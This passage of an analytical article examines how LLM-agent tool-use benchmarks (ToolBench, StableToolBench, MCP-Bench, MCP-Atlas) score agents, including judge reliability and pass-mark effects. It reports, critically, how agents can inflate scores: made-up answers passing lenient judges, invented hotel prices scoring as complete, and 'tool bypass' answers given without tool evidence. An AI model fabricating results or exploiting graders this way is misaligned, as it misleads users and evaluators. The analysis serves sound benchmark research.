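The judge first decides whether a request is solvable, meaning that at least one of the APIs the agent has could help. A request is unsolvable if all the APIs are irrelevant or if it contains bad information, such as an invalid email address. The verdict then depends on what the agent did:

| Request | What the agent did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Answered it completely | Pass |
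| Solvable | Tried all the APIs, got nothing useful, and gave up or said so | Pass |
| Solvable | Gave up after a few calls, or despite getting useful information | Fail |
| Solvable | Got useful information but gave an incomplete answer or a refusal | Fail |
| Unsolvable | Gave up or refused | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Found a real answer anyway | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Made up an answer | Fail |

If the judge can't tell whether an answer resolves a solvable request, the verdict is "unsure".

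The pass rate counts requests on which the agent gave up after trying everything, as well as requests it solved. This is reasonable, because no agent can book a hotel through a dead API, and admitting failure is better than inventing a booking. But it means that an agent can solve fewer requests than another and still have a higher pass rate. Suppose that 30 of 100 requests have dead tools. One agent solves 40 of the other 70 and gives up on the 30 only after trying everything, so its pass rate is 70%. Another solves 60 of the 70 but gives up after a single call on each of the 30, so its pass rate is 60%, even though it solved 20 more requests.

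The scoring procedure that Guo and colleagues describe is even more lenient than these rules. If the judge calls a request unsolvable, the agent passes no matter what it answered, so even a made-up answer can pass. The procedure also decides some "unsure" cases at random.

Du, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *AnyTool*, showed how far this can go. They picked APIs at random for each request, and the judge called nearly all the requests unsolvable, which gave a pass rate of 99.0%. In their notation, the original formula and their replacement are:

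$$R_{\text{old}}=\frac{\text{Non-solvable}+\text{Solved}}{\text{Non-solvable}+\text{Solved}+\text{Unsolved}},\qquad R_{\text{new}}=\frac{\text{Solved}}{\text{Solved}+\text{Unsolved}}$$

Du and colleagues also reviewed the 1,100 test requests by hand and kept the 632 that some API in the catalogue could solve. With oracle tools, ToolLLaMA solved 25.6% of these, compared with its original pass rate of 66.7%. GPT-4 solved 38.9%, compared with 71.1%. The new formula explains only part of the drop. They used GPT-4 as the judge, which was probably stricter than ChatGPT, and some APIs had probably stopped working by then. Some requests may also have needed an API that wasn't among the oracle tools.

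Du and colleagues' own agent, AnyTool, solved 58.2%, but it may have had an unfair advantage because GPT-4 both checks its answers along the way and grades the final one. If GPT-4 finds that an answer doesn't resolve the request, AnyTool searches for more tools and tries again. Without these retries, its score on one group of tasks fell from 58.9% to 19.6%. Much of the improvement from retrying could be real, since the retries bring in new tools, but an agent that keeps trying until GPT-4 approves will naturally do well when GPT-4 grades it.

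### What counts as a win

The pass rate doesn't measure how good an answer is, so Qin and colleagues added the win rate. The baseline is ChatGPT using the basic loop. If only one of the two attempts passes, that attempt wins. If both pass or both fail, the judge compares them on six criteria:

- how much of the necessary information the answer contains
- how accurately it describes what the agent did and what went wrong
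- how well it explains any failure
- how many milestones the agent reached
- how many potentially useful APIs it tried, with more being better
- how few calls it repeated, if both agents used the same number of APIs

A tie counts as half a win, so an agent exactly as good as the baseline should score 50%.

The fifth criterion rewards an agent for trying more APIs, whether or not they improve the answer. If one agent finds a good hotel with its first call and another tries three hotel APIs before recommending the same hotel, the second has the advantage, even though the user waited longer. The sixth criterion doesn't correct this, because it applies only when both agents used the same number of APIs.

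An agent can also have a respectable win rate while failing nearly every request. Claude 2 passed only 6.8% of requests with the basic loop, but it won 30.7% of its comparisons outright, and counting each tie as half a win raised its win rate to 34.4%. Under the rules, a failed attempt can win only against another failed attempt, so at least three-quarters of Claude 2's wins came from requests where both agents failed.

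### How well the judge agrees with people

To check ChatGPT's verdicts, Qin and colleagues had people grade attempts at 300 requests by each of four combinations of model and method. ChatGPT agreed with the human graders on 87.1% of pass verdicts and 80.3% of win verdicts. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out in an average, but if ChatGPT was usually too generous, the pass rates could be as much as 13 points too high.

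Human experts also often disagreed about which of two attempts was better, which surprised Qin and colleagues. Some preferred a quick answer from a few APIs, while others preferred an agent that tried them all to cross-check the information. The win-rate criteria reward the second approach. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating tool use fairly still needs much more work.

Later checks of ChatGPT's grading were less favourable. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, and Du and colleagues compared that model and GPT-4 with human graders on AnyTool's answers to one group of requests. Guo and colleagues took samples from their own experiments and had three people label them.

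| Question for the judge | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer solve the request? (Du and colleagues) | 73.9% | 96.5% |
| Does the answer solve the request? (Guo and colleagues) | 68% | 74% |
| Is the request solvable? (Guo and colleagues) | 65% | 80% |
| Which attempt is better? (Guo and colleagues) | 56% | 78% |

GPT-3.5 was especially poor at comparing attempts, doing little better than random guessing. GPT-4 looks excellent in one study and mediocre in the other, perhaps because Du and colleagues tested it only on one agent's answers to single-tool requests. Guo and colleagues also used only 50 questions for answers and 50 for comparisons, so the six-point difference on answers could easily be due to chance.

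### DFSDT, or how the harness raises the score

In the basic loop, known as ReAct, the agent has only one attempt. An early mistake can ruin it, for instance if the agent keeps calling an API in the wrong way. Qin and colleagues therefore developed a *depth-first search-based decision tree*, or DFSDT, which lets the agent back out:

1. The agent makes one call at a time, as in the basic loop.
2. If it sees no way forward, it calls a function to give up on that path.
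3. The harness returns to an earlier step, shows the model what it tried there before, and asks for something different.
4. The agent continues along the new path. The search ends when it finds an answer or uses up its budget.

A standard depth-first search would generate several options at each step and rank them, which takes many extra model calls. Qin and colleagues found that the first option usually ranked highest, so they skipped the ranking. If the agent never backtracks, DFSDT works like the basic loop and makes no more model calls.

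These are the main results from 2023, for models that are now long out of date:

| Model | Pass rate, basic loop | Pass rate, DFSDT | Win rate, basic loop | Win rate, DFSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.2% | 71.1% | 64.4% | 70.4% |
| ChatGPT | 40.2% | 64.8% | baseline | 64.3% |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0% | 66.7% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 16.5% | 43.1% | 33.2% | 46.3% |
| Claude 2 | 6.8% | 22.6% | 34.4% | 43.5% |

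DFSDT raised ChatGPT's pass rate by almost 25 points, more than the 17 points gained by switching from ChatGPT to GPT-4 without DFSDT. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both used the same method.

DFSDT's extra model calls explain only part of its gain. In a separate test, Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT repeat the basic loop until it had cost as much as DFSDT, and counted a request as passed if any attempt succeeded. This raised the pass rate from 35.3% to 44.5%, but DFSDT reached 63.8%. Its lead was largest on requests that needed several tools.

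Some of the gain may come from the pass rules, though. An agent that keeps backing out and trying something else is more likely to have tried every API by the time it gives up, and that counts as a pass. In February 2024, Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 three times with each method on the same 200 single-tool requests, with ChatGPT as the judge. On average, each run gave:

| | Basic loop | DFSDT |
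|---|---|---|
| Requests judged unsolvable | 31 | 60 |
| Answers judged to solve the request | 18 | 20 |
| Pass rate | 34% | 51% |

The requests and their tools were the same, so the number of unsolvable requests shouldn't have changed. DFSDT's pass rate was 17 points higher even though it solved hardly any more requests. This doesn't prove that DFSDT solved so few additional requests in 2023, because many more APIs had stopped working by 2024. But when Du and colleagues counted only solved requests, DFSDT raised GPT-3.5's score from 28.3% to 33.5%, a gain of about 5 points instead of 25.

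### StableToolBench's solvable tasks

Guo and colleagues replaced the live APIs with a virtual server and changed the scoring. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 judged in advance which of the 1,100 requests were solvable, and the researchers kept 765. Every agent now gets the same tasks, and the judge, now GPT-4 Turbo instead of ChatGPT, no longer decides during grading whether each task is solvable.

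The new *solvable pass rate* gives a solved request 1, one judged unsure 0.5 and an unsolved one 0, so an agent should no longer get credit for giving up. (The paper's wording gives the 0.5 to unsolved requests, presumably by mistake.) In the *solvable win rate*, a solved attempt beats an unsolved one, and GPT-4 Turbo decides the other cases.

| Model and method | Pass rate, 2023 | Solvable pass rate, May 2024 | Solvable win rate, May 2024 |
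|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, basic loop | 40.2% | 46.6% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5, DFSDT | 64.8% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4, basic loop | 57.2% | 48.2% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4, DFSDT | 71.1% | 58.5% | 64.7% |
| ToolLLaMA, basic loop | 29.0% | 33.9% | 31.2% |
| ToolLLaMA, DFSDT | 66.7% | 46.6% | 47.7% |

ToolLLaMA with DFSDT had the largest drop. In 2023 it scored slightly higher than ChatGPT with the same method, but under the new scoring it was 16 points behind. ChatGPT, the original judge, may have favoured ToolLLaMA's answers because they resembled its own, since Qin and colleagues had trained ToolLLaMA on ChatGPT's solutions. The virtual server and the new set of tasks could also have contributed. DFSDT still helped all three models under the new scoring, so its benefit did not come only from the old pass rules.

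Some of the 765 tasks listed as solvable are probably impossible, so even a perfect agent might not reach 100%. In Guo and colleagues' check, the three models that chose the tasks were right about solvability only 71% to 82% of the time. Du and colleagues kept only 632 requests, even though they accepted a request if any API in the whole catalogue could solve it.

A stronger judge also doesn't guarantee stable scores, because its developer may update it. In February 2024, Guo and colleagues reported solvable pass rates with DFSDT of 68.1% for GPT-3.5, 69.7% for GPT-4 and 73.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. In May, with a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the same models scored 63.0%, 58.5% and 60.6%, which put GPT-3.5, the weakest model, first. They don't explain the change, and differences between the agents' runs may have contributed. Their margins of error, mostly about one point, come from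 grading a single run three times, so they don't cover variation between runs or between versions of the judge.

The two scores can rank agents differently. In May, GPT-4 Turbo with the basic loop had a solvable pass rate of 53.1%, ten points below GPT-3.5 with DFSDT, but a win rate of 71.3%, almost seven points above it.

In their 2025 paper introducing MirrorAPI, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade runs that ToolBench's developers had released. GPT-4 with DFSDT passed fewer than 20% of the solvable tasks and ToolLLaMA fewer than 10%. Guo and colleagues attribute the low pass rates to a stricter judge and to the many tools that had failed during the runs. They also report that the models' ranking stayed the same, which is true only when the models use the same method. ToolLLaMA with DFSDT was almost ten points ahead of GPT-4 with the basic loop in 2023 but behind it in the regrading.

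### Final Answer Completeness

Guo and colleagues also proposed a simpler score, *Final Answer Completeness*. The judge reads only the request and the final answer, and decides whether the answer covers everything the user asked for. An agent therefore gets no credit for trying more APIs.

Guo and colleagues trained their own judge to avoid depending on a commercial model that might change. Three OpenAI models graded 3,714 examples from ToolBench's training data, and the team used these grades to train Llama 3.1 8B. On 77 examples that two people had also graded, the judge agreed with each person 88.3% of the time. The two people agreed with each other 92.2% of the time, so there wasn't much room to do better. Anyone can keep using the same judge, which makes scores easier to compare over time.

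A complete answer can still be false. Under the grading instructions, the judge should assume that the information is accurate unless there is a severe error that conflicts with common knowledge, avoid being too harsh, and accept a genuine attempt. An agent that invents the price of a hotel room can therefore score as well as one that looked it up. With MirrorAPI-Cache as the simulator, GPT-4o with DFSDT scored 45.3% on completeness but had a solvable pass rate of 30.9%.

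Even with simulated tools, a judge could check whether the answer matches what the tools returned, but this one never sees the tool results.

The new scores also no longer separate an agent that tried every API from one that stopped at the first error. ToolBench's original rules made that useful distinction, although they gave too much credit to agents that gave up. A benchmark with realistic failures would need it, and Guo and colleagues say that researchers could add such failures to MirrorAPI.

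### How researchers use the benchmark in 2026

Several 2026 papers use StableToolBench to test ways of making small models better at using tools. In *ToolOmni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to search ToolBench's catalogue before making any calls. With GPT-5 as the judge, it had a solvable pass rate of 54.1%, compared with 43.3% for ToolLLaMA and 42.4% for GPT-3.5, which both used ToolBench's retriever. With oracle tools, ToolOmni scored 54.7% and GPT-3.5 scored 53.0%, a difference that could easily be chance with 765 tasks. ToolLLaMA and GPT-3.5 are also both models from 2023, so these results don't show how ToolOmni compares with current ones.

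*ParaTool* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026, a different team from WildToolBench's) stores what a model needs to know about each tool in a small set of extra parameters, so the documentation doesn't have to be in the prompt. Its best model passed 76.0% of the 765 tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge. ToolOmni was tested with a different judge and set-up, so this score doesn't show that ParaTool is better.

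Win rates are also hard to compare because papers use different baselines. ParaTool's best win rate was 80.8%, measured against the same small model with the tools' documentation in its prompt. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) still uses GPT-3.5 with the basic loop as its baseline.

ToolLLaMA's pass rates show how much the scores depend on the study:

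| Study | Judge | ToolLLaMA's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, 2023 results | ChatGPT | 66.7% |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-4 | 25.6% |
| Guo and colleagues, StableToolBench | GPT-4 Turbo | 46.6% |
| Guo and colleagues, MirrorAPI-Cache | GPT-4o | 22.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, oracle tools | GPT-5 | 42.9% |
| Yu and colleagues, retrained on newer models | GPT-4o | 65.4% and 68.3% |

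The tools, tasks and step limits also varied, so the judge doesn't account for all of the differences. But a new method's score is meaningful only when compared with a baseline that the same researchers ran under the same conditions.

Some researchers keep ToolBench's tasks but replace its scores. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) splits each request into subtasks and reports success rates for both the subtasks and the whole requests. With several versions of the tool descriptions, GPT-4.1 completed between 60% and 65% of the subtasks in multi-step requests, but no more than 44% of the whole requests. If a request called for a hotel and a flight, an agent that found only the hotel would score the same under ToolBench's pass rate as one that found neither.

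## MCP-Bench's rule checks and judge ratings

ToolBench's pass rate reduces each attempt to a single verdict. In MCP-Bench, Wang and colleagues give each attempt nine scores. A program calculates three from the tool calls, and an LLM judge rates the other six from 1 to 10. An overall score between 0 and 1 combines all nine.

### Three checks on the calls

The program works out what share of the agent's calls used a real tool, fitted the tool's schema and returned a result. With $E$ for all the calls in a task, $e$ for a single call and $T_{\text{available}}$ for the tools that the agent can use, the formulas are:

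$$R_{\text{valid}}=\frac{|\{e\in E:\text{tool}(e)\in T_{\text{available}}\}|}{|E|}$$

$$C_{\text{schema}}=\frac{|\{e\in E:\text{valid\_tool}(e)\wedge\text{valid\_schema}(e)\}|}{|\{e\in E:\text{valid\_tool}(e)\}|}$$

$$R_{\text{success}}=\frac{|\{e\in E:\text{success}(e)\}|}{|E|}$$

Suppose an agent makes 20 calls in the Yosemite task. One is to `find_showers`, which doesn't exist. Another asks `maps_elevation` for a height without giving a location. A third is correct but fails because the parks service is down. The agent's valid tool name rate is 19 out of 20, or 95%. Its schema compliance rate is 18 out of 19, also about 95%, because calls to nonexistent tools don't count. Its execution success rate is 17 out of 20, or 85%.

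These checks are weak evidence that the calls were useful. A call with the wrong height for a child passes all three. An agent can also raise its rates by repeating calls that work. Twenty more successful weather lookups would raise the camping agent's execution success rate from 85% to 92.5% without helping the camper.

A call can fail the schema check and still pass the success check. Llama 3.2 90B followed the schema in 85.0% of its calls to real tools, but 90.9% of all its calls succeeded. Either some servers accept inputs that their schemas forbid, or the harness counts some error messages as results.

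Wang and colleagues' introduction also lists the order of dependent calls among the rule checks, but they give no formula for it and leave it to the judge.

### Six ratings from the judge

The ratings come in three groups of two:

| Group | Rating | What the judge estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Task fulfilment | Share of the requirements that the agent met |
| Task completion | Information grounding | Share of the answer's factual statements that tool results support |
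| Tool usage | Tool appropriateness | Share of the chosen tools that were the best for the job |
| Tool usage | Parameter accuracy | Share of calls with complete and accurate parameters |
| Planning | Dependency awareness | Share of the dependency chains that the agent handled correctly |
| Planning | Parallelism and efficiency | How well the agent avoided redundant calls and ran independent ones together |

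The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, receives the user's message, the list of available tools, the final answer, the number of rounds and a summary of what the agent did. It also receives two documents that the agent never sees: the detailed version of the task, before o4-mini rewrote it as a chatty message, and an analysis of the task's dependencies that o4-mini wrote alongside the detailed version.

The detailed version gives the judge a firmer basis for its ratings, but it can also be unfair to the agent. The prompt warns the judge that an agent may interpret the chatty message differently and still be right, but it also requires the judge to rate task completion and tool selection against the detailed version. If the rewriting left a requirement out of the chatty message, the agent can lose points for not meeting it.

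Each rating is supposed to reflect the percentage of requirements that the agent completes perfectly. An agent that does this for 40% to 60% of them gets between 4 and 6, and one that does it for at least 90% gets a 9 or 10. To complete a requirement perfectly, the agent must choose the best tool, not just one that works, and give it ideal parameters. It must also make no redundant calls, recover from every error, run calls in parallel where possible and keep its output concise. In one of the prompt's examples, a part of the task that the agent completed correctly but with one redundant call counts as 0% perfect.

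The prompt also tells the judge to start from a 4 or 5, to expect most attempts to score between 4 and 6, and to treat anything from 8 up as exceptional. Its examples give a fault rate of 20% a 7 in one place and an 8 in another. GPT-5's average of 0.677 for task fulfilment therefore doesn't mean that it met 68% of the requirements. Wang and colleagues note that the judge's ratings still leave plenty of room for improvement, but some of that room comes from a prompt that pushes scores towards the middle.

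*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) uses nearly the same percentage bands for information grounding, so its ratings may be just as hard to interpret.

Because the order of the criteria can influence an LLM judge, Wang and colleagues shuffle the groups, and the ratings within each group, to make five versions of the prompt. The judge scores every attempt once with each version, and the benchmark averages the results. This reduces random variation and the effect of order, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time, such as relying on a faulty dependency analysis.

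### Recomputing two overall scores

Wang and colleagues average the scores within each group and then average the four groups:

$$\text{Overall}=\frac{S+C+U+P}{4}$$

$S$ is the average of the three rule checks, and $C$, $U$ and $P$ are the averages for task completion, tool usage and planning, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These are the results for the best and worst of the 20 models in the paper:

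| | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checks | 0.995 | 0.921 |
| Task completion | 0.753 | 0.278 |
| Tool usage | 0.758 | 0.331 |
| Planning | 0.494 | 0.181 |
| **Overall** | **0.75** | **0.43** |
| Overall without the rule checks | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.43, but 54% of that comes from the rule checks. The judge's ratings average only 0.26, so the overall score doesn't mean that the model does nearly half of what users want. An agent could look up the current weather in Yosemite, ignore the rest of the camper's message and still get 0.25 from the rule checks alone.

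Task fulfilment, the rating closest to what a user cares about, makes up only an eighth of the overall score. The rating for parallelism and efficiency has the same weight, so an agent gains as much from running its calls in parallel as from meeting more of the user's requirements.

Wang and colleagues reply that the ranking hardly changed when they gave more weight to task completion or planning. The published averages support this. Without the rule checks, only two pairs of neighbouring models swap places, Claude Sonnet 4 with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 70B with Amazon's Nova Micro. The rule checks barely affect the ranking because every model does well on them, gaining between 0.23 and 0.25 on its overall score.

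But a stable ranking doesn't show what a score of 0.75 means. Adding 0.24 to every model's score would keep the order the same while making the weak models look much better than they are. The overall score isn't a pass rate, and it has no set threshold for when an answer is good enough to use.

Reweighting also doesn't test the judge, because if o4-mini overrates a model in every category, no choice of weights will reveal it. Wang and colleagues note that the groups are strongly correlated, as one would expect if good models are good at everything. But the judge gives all six ratings in a single reply, so a good impression of the answer could also raise its ratings for planning.

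Wang and colleagues describe the rule checks as sanity checks, useful mainly for weaker models and for telling a badly formed call from a bad plan. Reporting them separately and leaving them out of the average would be a simple way to reflect that.

The comparison between single-server and multi-server tasks is also less clear than the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues conclude that weaker models get noticeably worse with more servers while strong ones are much more stable. GPT-5 fits this pattern, scoring 0.749 on single-server tasks and 0.750 on multi-server ones. But Qwen3-235B, which they count among the stable models, fell from 0.702 to 0.649, while Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 0.438 to 0.415. The judge also has instructions not to penalize agents for task complexity, so four errors in 20 steps should score the same as one error in five. If longer tasks simply give an agent more chances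 to go wrong, these ratings will hide much of the effect.

These results are from 2025, so they don't show what current models can do. A copy of the project's leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the same 20 models, with GPT-5 first. Bandi and colleagues tested newer models on MCP-Atlas, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but scores from the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

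### How well the judge agrees with people

To validate the judge, Wang and colleagues made 50 tasks with two servers, one for web search and one for time and calendars. Three people read the judge's scores and marked each one 0 if they disagreed, 1 if they partly agreed and 2 if they fully agreed.

| Judge | Average agreement, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| o4-mini, full method | 1.43 |
| o4-mini, without shuffling and averaging | 1.24 |
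| o4-mini, without the detailed scoring criteria | 1.09 |
| GPT-4o mini, full method | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, full method | 1.48 |

The detailed criteria made the biggest difference for o4-mini. Shuffling and averaging also helped, but Wang and colleagues removed both at once, so averaging several runs might have been enough on its own.

MCP-Bench calls its average agreement score of 1.43 out of 2 reasonably strong. The average is hard to interpret because very different results could produce it. The annotators might have fully agreed with 43% of the judge's scores and partly agreed with the rest. Or they might have fully agreed with about 72% and rejected the other 28%, which would be much more worrying. They were also reacting to scores the judge had already given, and people often accept a plausible number when they would have chosen a different one themselves.

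Wang and colleagues also compared the judge's scores directly with human scores and found an average difference of 0.14. If this is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the published ratings, it is larger than GPT-5's lead over o3 on any of the six ratings. Over 104 tasks, errors in both directions would mostly cancel out, but errors that favour one model would not.

In another test, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each judged the same 50 tasks. The standard deviation of their task completion scores was 16.8% of the mean without shuffling and averaging, and 15.1% with them. For a task with a mean score of 6 out of 10, 15.1% is about 0.9 points, so scores still depend on which model is the judge.

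The main weakness is the choice of tasks. The web search server isn't one of MCP-Bench's 28 servers, and two servers can't represent a catalogue that includes medical calculators, matrix algebra and cryptocurrency exchanges. A judge may correctly rate whether an agent found the right web page but miss that it used the wrong formula for kidney function.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) reused the ratings with a different judge, GPT-4o mini, on 25 single-server tasks they generated with MCP-Bench's method. When the tools worked normally, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b averaged 8.08 out of 10 for task completion. With o4-mini as the judge, the same two models averaged about 0.63 out of 1 on MCP-Bench's own single-server tasks. The judge may not be the main reason for the gap, because the new tasks had no distractor servers and most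 of the runs used other harnesses. Still, GPT-4o mini was the judge that people agreed with least in Wang and colleagues' test.

Iannillo and colleagues also show why separate ratings are useful. In 37 of 900 runs without deliberate faults, the judge gave at least 4 for task fulfilment but less than 2 for tool appropriateness. They call this "tool bypass", because the agent gave a plausible answer without evidence from the tools. A judge that rated only the answer could easily have passed those runs.

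### One model writes the tasks and grades them

MCP-Bench used OpenAI's o4-mini to write its tasks, analyse their dependencies, rate their quality and then judge the agents. If o4-mini makes a mistake about a tool when writing a task, it will probably make the same mistake when grading the answer. It might also give higher scores to agents that work as it does. The three models with the highest overall scores, GPT-5, o3 and gpt-oss-120b, are all from OpenAI.

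Wang and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that writing tasks and judging them require similar abilities, such as following instructions and understanding schemas. Claude Sonnet 4 was only slightly better as a judge, scoring 1.48 to o4-mini's 1.43, but it cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for o4-mini. They conclude that their method isn't strongly biased towards OpenAI's models.

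The experiment can't support that conclusion, because every agent in it was an OpenAI model. Testing whether o4-mini favours OpenAI would require comparing its ratings of OpenAI's models with its ratings of other companies' models. The researchers could have Claude Sonnet 4 regrade all 20 models and check whether OpenAI's models fall in the ranking. OpenAI's models may well have been the best in 2025, in which case the ranking would stay much the same.

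Changing the judge would also leave the first problem in place, because any judge would still work from o4-mini's description of the task and its dependencies. People inspected that description, but they also approved the patient task, in which the fruit lookup doesn't depend on any of the medical results.

### Do the planning ratings penalise valid alternatives?

Most complex tasks have several good solutions, but the judge gets only one dependency analysis. To allow for this, the prompt includes an instruction not to base planning ratings on the number of steps or on exact conformity with the analysis. But the judge must also refer to the analysis when explaining both planning ratings, and must expect the best choice of tool rather than one that works.

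Suppose the analysis for the Yosemite task has the agent look up each campground's coordinates on Google Maps before measuring the drive. An agent that gets the coordinates from the parks service instead can skip the lookup and give an equally good answer with fewer calls, but a judge that counts completed dependency chains could mark one as missing.

MCP-Bench may also score double-checking inconsistently. The prompt o4-mini used to write the tasks suggested verifying important findings with several tools, but the judge's prompt treats unnecessary calls as a fault. An agent that checks a campground's opening dates with a second source could therefore gain points for following the analysis or lose them for redundancy.

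*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), a paper on finding faults in agent benchmarks, lists graders that penalise valid, functionally equivalent alternatives as a type of defect. We don't know whether MCP-Bench has this defect, or how badly, because the validation never compared different plans for the same task. Researchers could test for it by giving the judge two plans that experts consider equally good, along with an analysis that matches only one of them, and then repeating the test with an analysis that matches the other. If the judge gave the higher rating to whichever plan matched the analysis, it would be rewarding conformity.

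The problem probably affects dependency awareness more than the judgment of the answer. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) scores the effects of an agent's actions, which should give agents more freedom in how they complete a task.

Another weakness is that a careful agent that works one step at a time scores badly on parallelism and efficiency, however good its answer is. Under the scoring criteria, an agent that runs fewer than 30% of its independent steps in parallel gets between 1 and 3, even if it makes no redundant calls. No model averaged more than 0.36 on this measure, and GPT-5 came third with 0.339, behind o3 and Qwen3-235B.

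The rating also seems to depend little on the number of calls. GPT-5 averaged 79 calls per task and Qwen3-235B averaged 16, but their ratings were almost the same. GPT-5's extra calls may have been worthwhile, since it scored higher on task fulfilment and grounding. For someone who pays per call, though, the two agents aren't equally efficient.

### How GPT-5's plans failed

Wang and colleagues read GPT-5's trajectories for the single-server tasks and sorted its planning failures into six types:

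| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order or broken dependency | 25.8% | Carrying out a step before the one it depends on |
| Redundant steps | 22.6% | Calling the same API again for the same information |
| Task broken down incorrectly | 21.5% | Leaving out a required tool |
| Missed chance to work in parallel | 14.0% | Making independent calls one at a time |
| Losing track of progress or the goal | 8.6% | Forgetting a result and fetching it again |
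| Faulty conditional logic | 7.5% | Following every branch of an if–else instruction |

Redundant steps and missed chances to work in parallel make up 37% of the failures and mostly waste time and money. Redundancy typically added two or three steps, and Wang and colleagues note that the answer is often still correct when an agent fails to work in parallel. Errors in ordering steps or breaking down the task are more serious because they can leave the agent with missing or wrong information.

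Some of the tool choices counted as failures may have been valid alternatives. Wang and colleagues count replacing "mandated tools" with inappropriate ones as an error, but the chatty messages are supposed to leave out tool names, so GPT-5 usually couldn't have known that a tool was mandatory. Whether the replacement was still a poor choice depends on what it returned.

The same goes for following every branch. In the portfolio task, an earlier result determines which of two methods the agent should use to invert a matrix. If the agent calculates both inverses in the same round as that result, it can report the right one without waiting another round. Many users would accept one unnecessary call to save that time.

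The analysis covers only single-server tasks, so it leaves out the failures most relevant to cross-domain work, such as passing a campground's location from the parks server to the maps server in the wrong format. GPT-5's average score for dependency awareness was higher on multi-server tasks (0.676) than on single-server tasks (0.627). The tasks were different, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 plans better across servers. Nobody has published a similar breakdown of its multi-server failures that could help explain the difference.

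## Scoring by claims and by program

MCP-Bench rates how an agent worked as well as what it achieved. MCP-Atlas checks only the agent's final answer, which it compares with a list of facts. Other benchmarks use a program to check the results of the agent's work, such as a file, a grade or a database record.

### How MCP-Atlas scores an answer

Every MCP-Atlas task has a list of *claims*, which are single factual statements that a correct answer must contain. The lists average 4.7 claims and range from 1 to 23. Bandi and colleagues score an answer in three steps:

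1. **Judge each claim.** An LLM judge gets one claim and the agent's final answer, without the user's request, the tool calls or the other claims. It gives 1 if the answer covers the claim fully, 0.5 if it covers part of it and 0 if it doesn't cover it. Numbers generally match if they are within 5%, so €208 would count as correct for a €200 hotel room.
2. **Average the scores.** The result is the answer's *coverage*.
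3. **Apply the pass mark.** The agent passes if coverage is at least 0.75.

With $s_j$ for the score on claim $j$ and $m$ for the number of claims, the agent passes if

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_j\ \ge\ 0.75,\qquad s_j\in\{0,\,0.5,\,1\}$$

The score doesn't depend on the experts' reference solution. An agent gets the same credit whether it looks up a campground's elevation on a map server or finds it with a web search. This avoids the problem with MCP-Bench's planning ratings, where the judge may prefer a plan that resembles the one it was given.

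In the advertising task from earlier, the user wants a paper's abstract, and the date and locality of the campaign with the biggest engagement rate. The task has five claims:

1. the paper exists and has a certain title
2. its abstract, in full
3. three campaigns tie for the highest engagement rate, at 15%
4. they started on 24 June 2022, 20 September 2019 and 9 September 2017
5. their localities are National, International and International

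Here is how some possible answers would probably score, if the judge gives half marks for one date or locality out of three:

| Answer | Scores on claims 1–5 | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | Pass |
| All the localities wrong | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | Pass |
| Only one of the tied campaigns | 1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6 | Fail |
| Campaigns correct, paper not found | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | Fail |

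The second answer passes even though it gets one of the three requested items completely wrong. The third fails, although the user asked about a single campaign and everything in the answer is true. It is incomplete because the agent should have mentioned the tie.

The last three claims also come from the same database query, so they aren't independent tests of the agent's ability. An agent that can't find the database loses all three.

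### How the number of claims changes the pass mark

An agent can get one claim in four wrong and pass, with a coverage of 0.75, but it fails if it gets one in three wrong, with 0.67. The table shows how many claims a passing answer can get completely wrong. The last column gives the chance of passing for an agent that gets each claim right 80% of the time, assuming the claims are independent and the judge gives no half marks.

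| Claims in the list | Can be completely wrong | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 2 | 0 | 64% |
| 3 | 0 | 51% |
| 4 | 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 1 | 74% |
| 7 | 1 | 58% |
| 8 | 2 | 80% |

Going from three claims to four makes the task much easier to pass, even though the agent has to find more. A task writer could make the task easier in this way without noticing, for example by splitting "the campground has showers and drinking water" into two claims. Across 1,000 tasks this affects every model, so it matters less for ranking models than for interpreting a pass on a single task.

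The pass rate also depends heavily on the pass mark. GPT-5.5 passes 90% of tasks with a pass mark of 0.5, 75% with 0.75 and 56% with 0.9. So about a quarter of the answers that pass at 0.75 have coverage below 0.9, which means each has at least one claim that is missing or at least partly wrong. A pass mark of 0.9 would require a perfect score on any task with fewer than five claims.

### What claim lists leave out

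Every claim has the same weight, however important it is. Suppose the Yosemite task had eight claims, one of which was that the road to the campground was closed. An agent that got the other seven right would score 0.88 and pass, even though a camper relying on its answer would find the road closed. Designers could fix this by marking some claims as essential and failing any answer that misses one.

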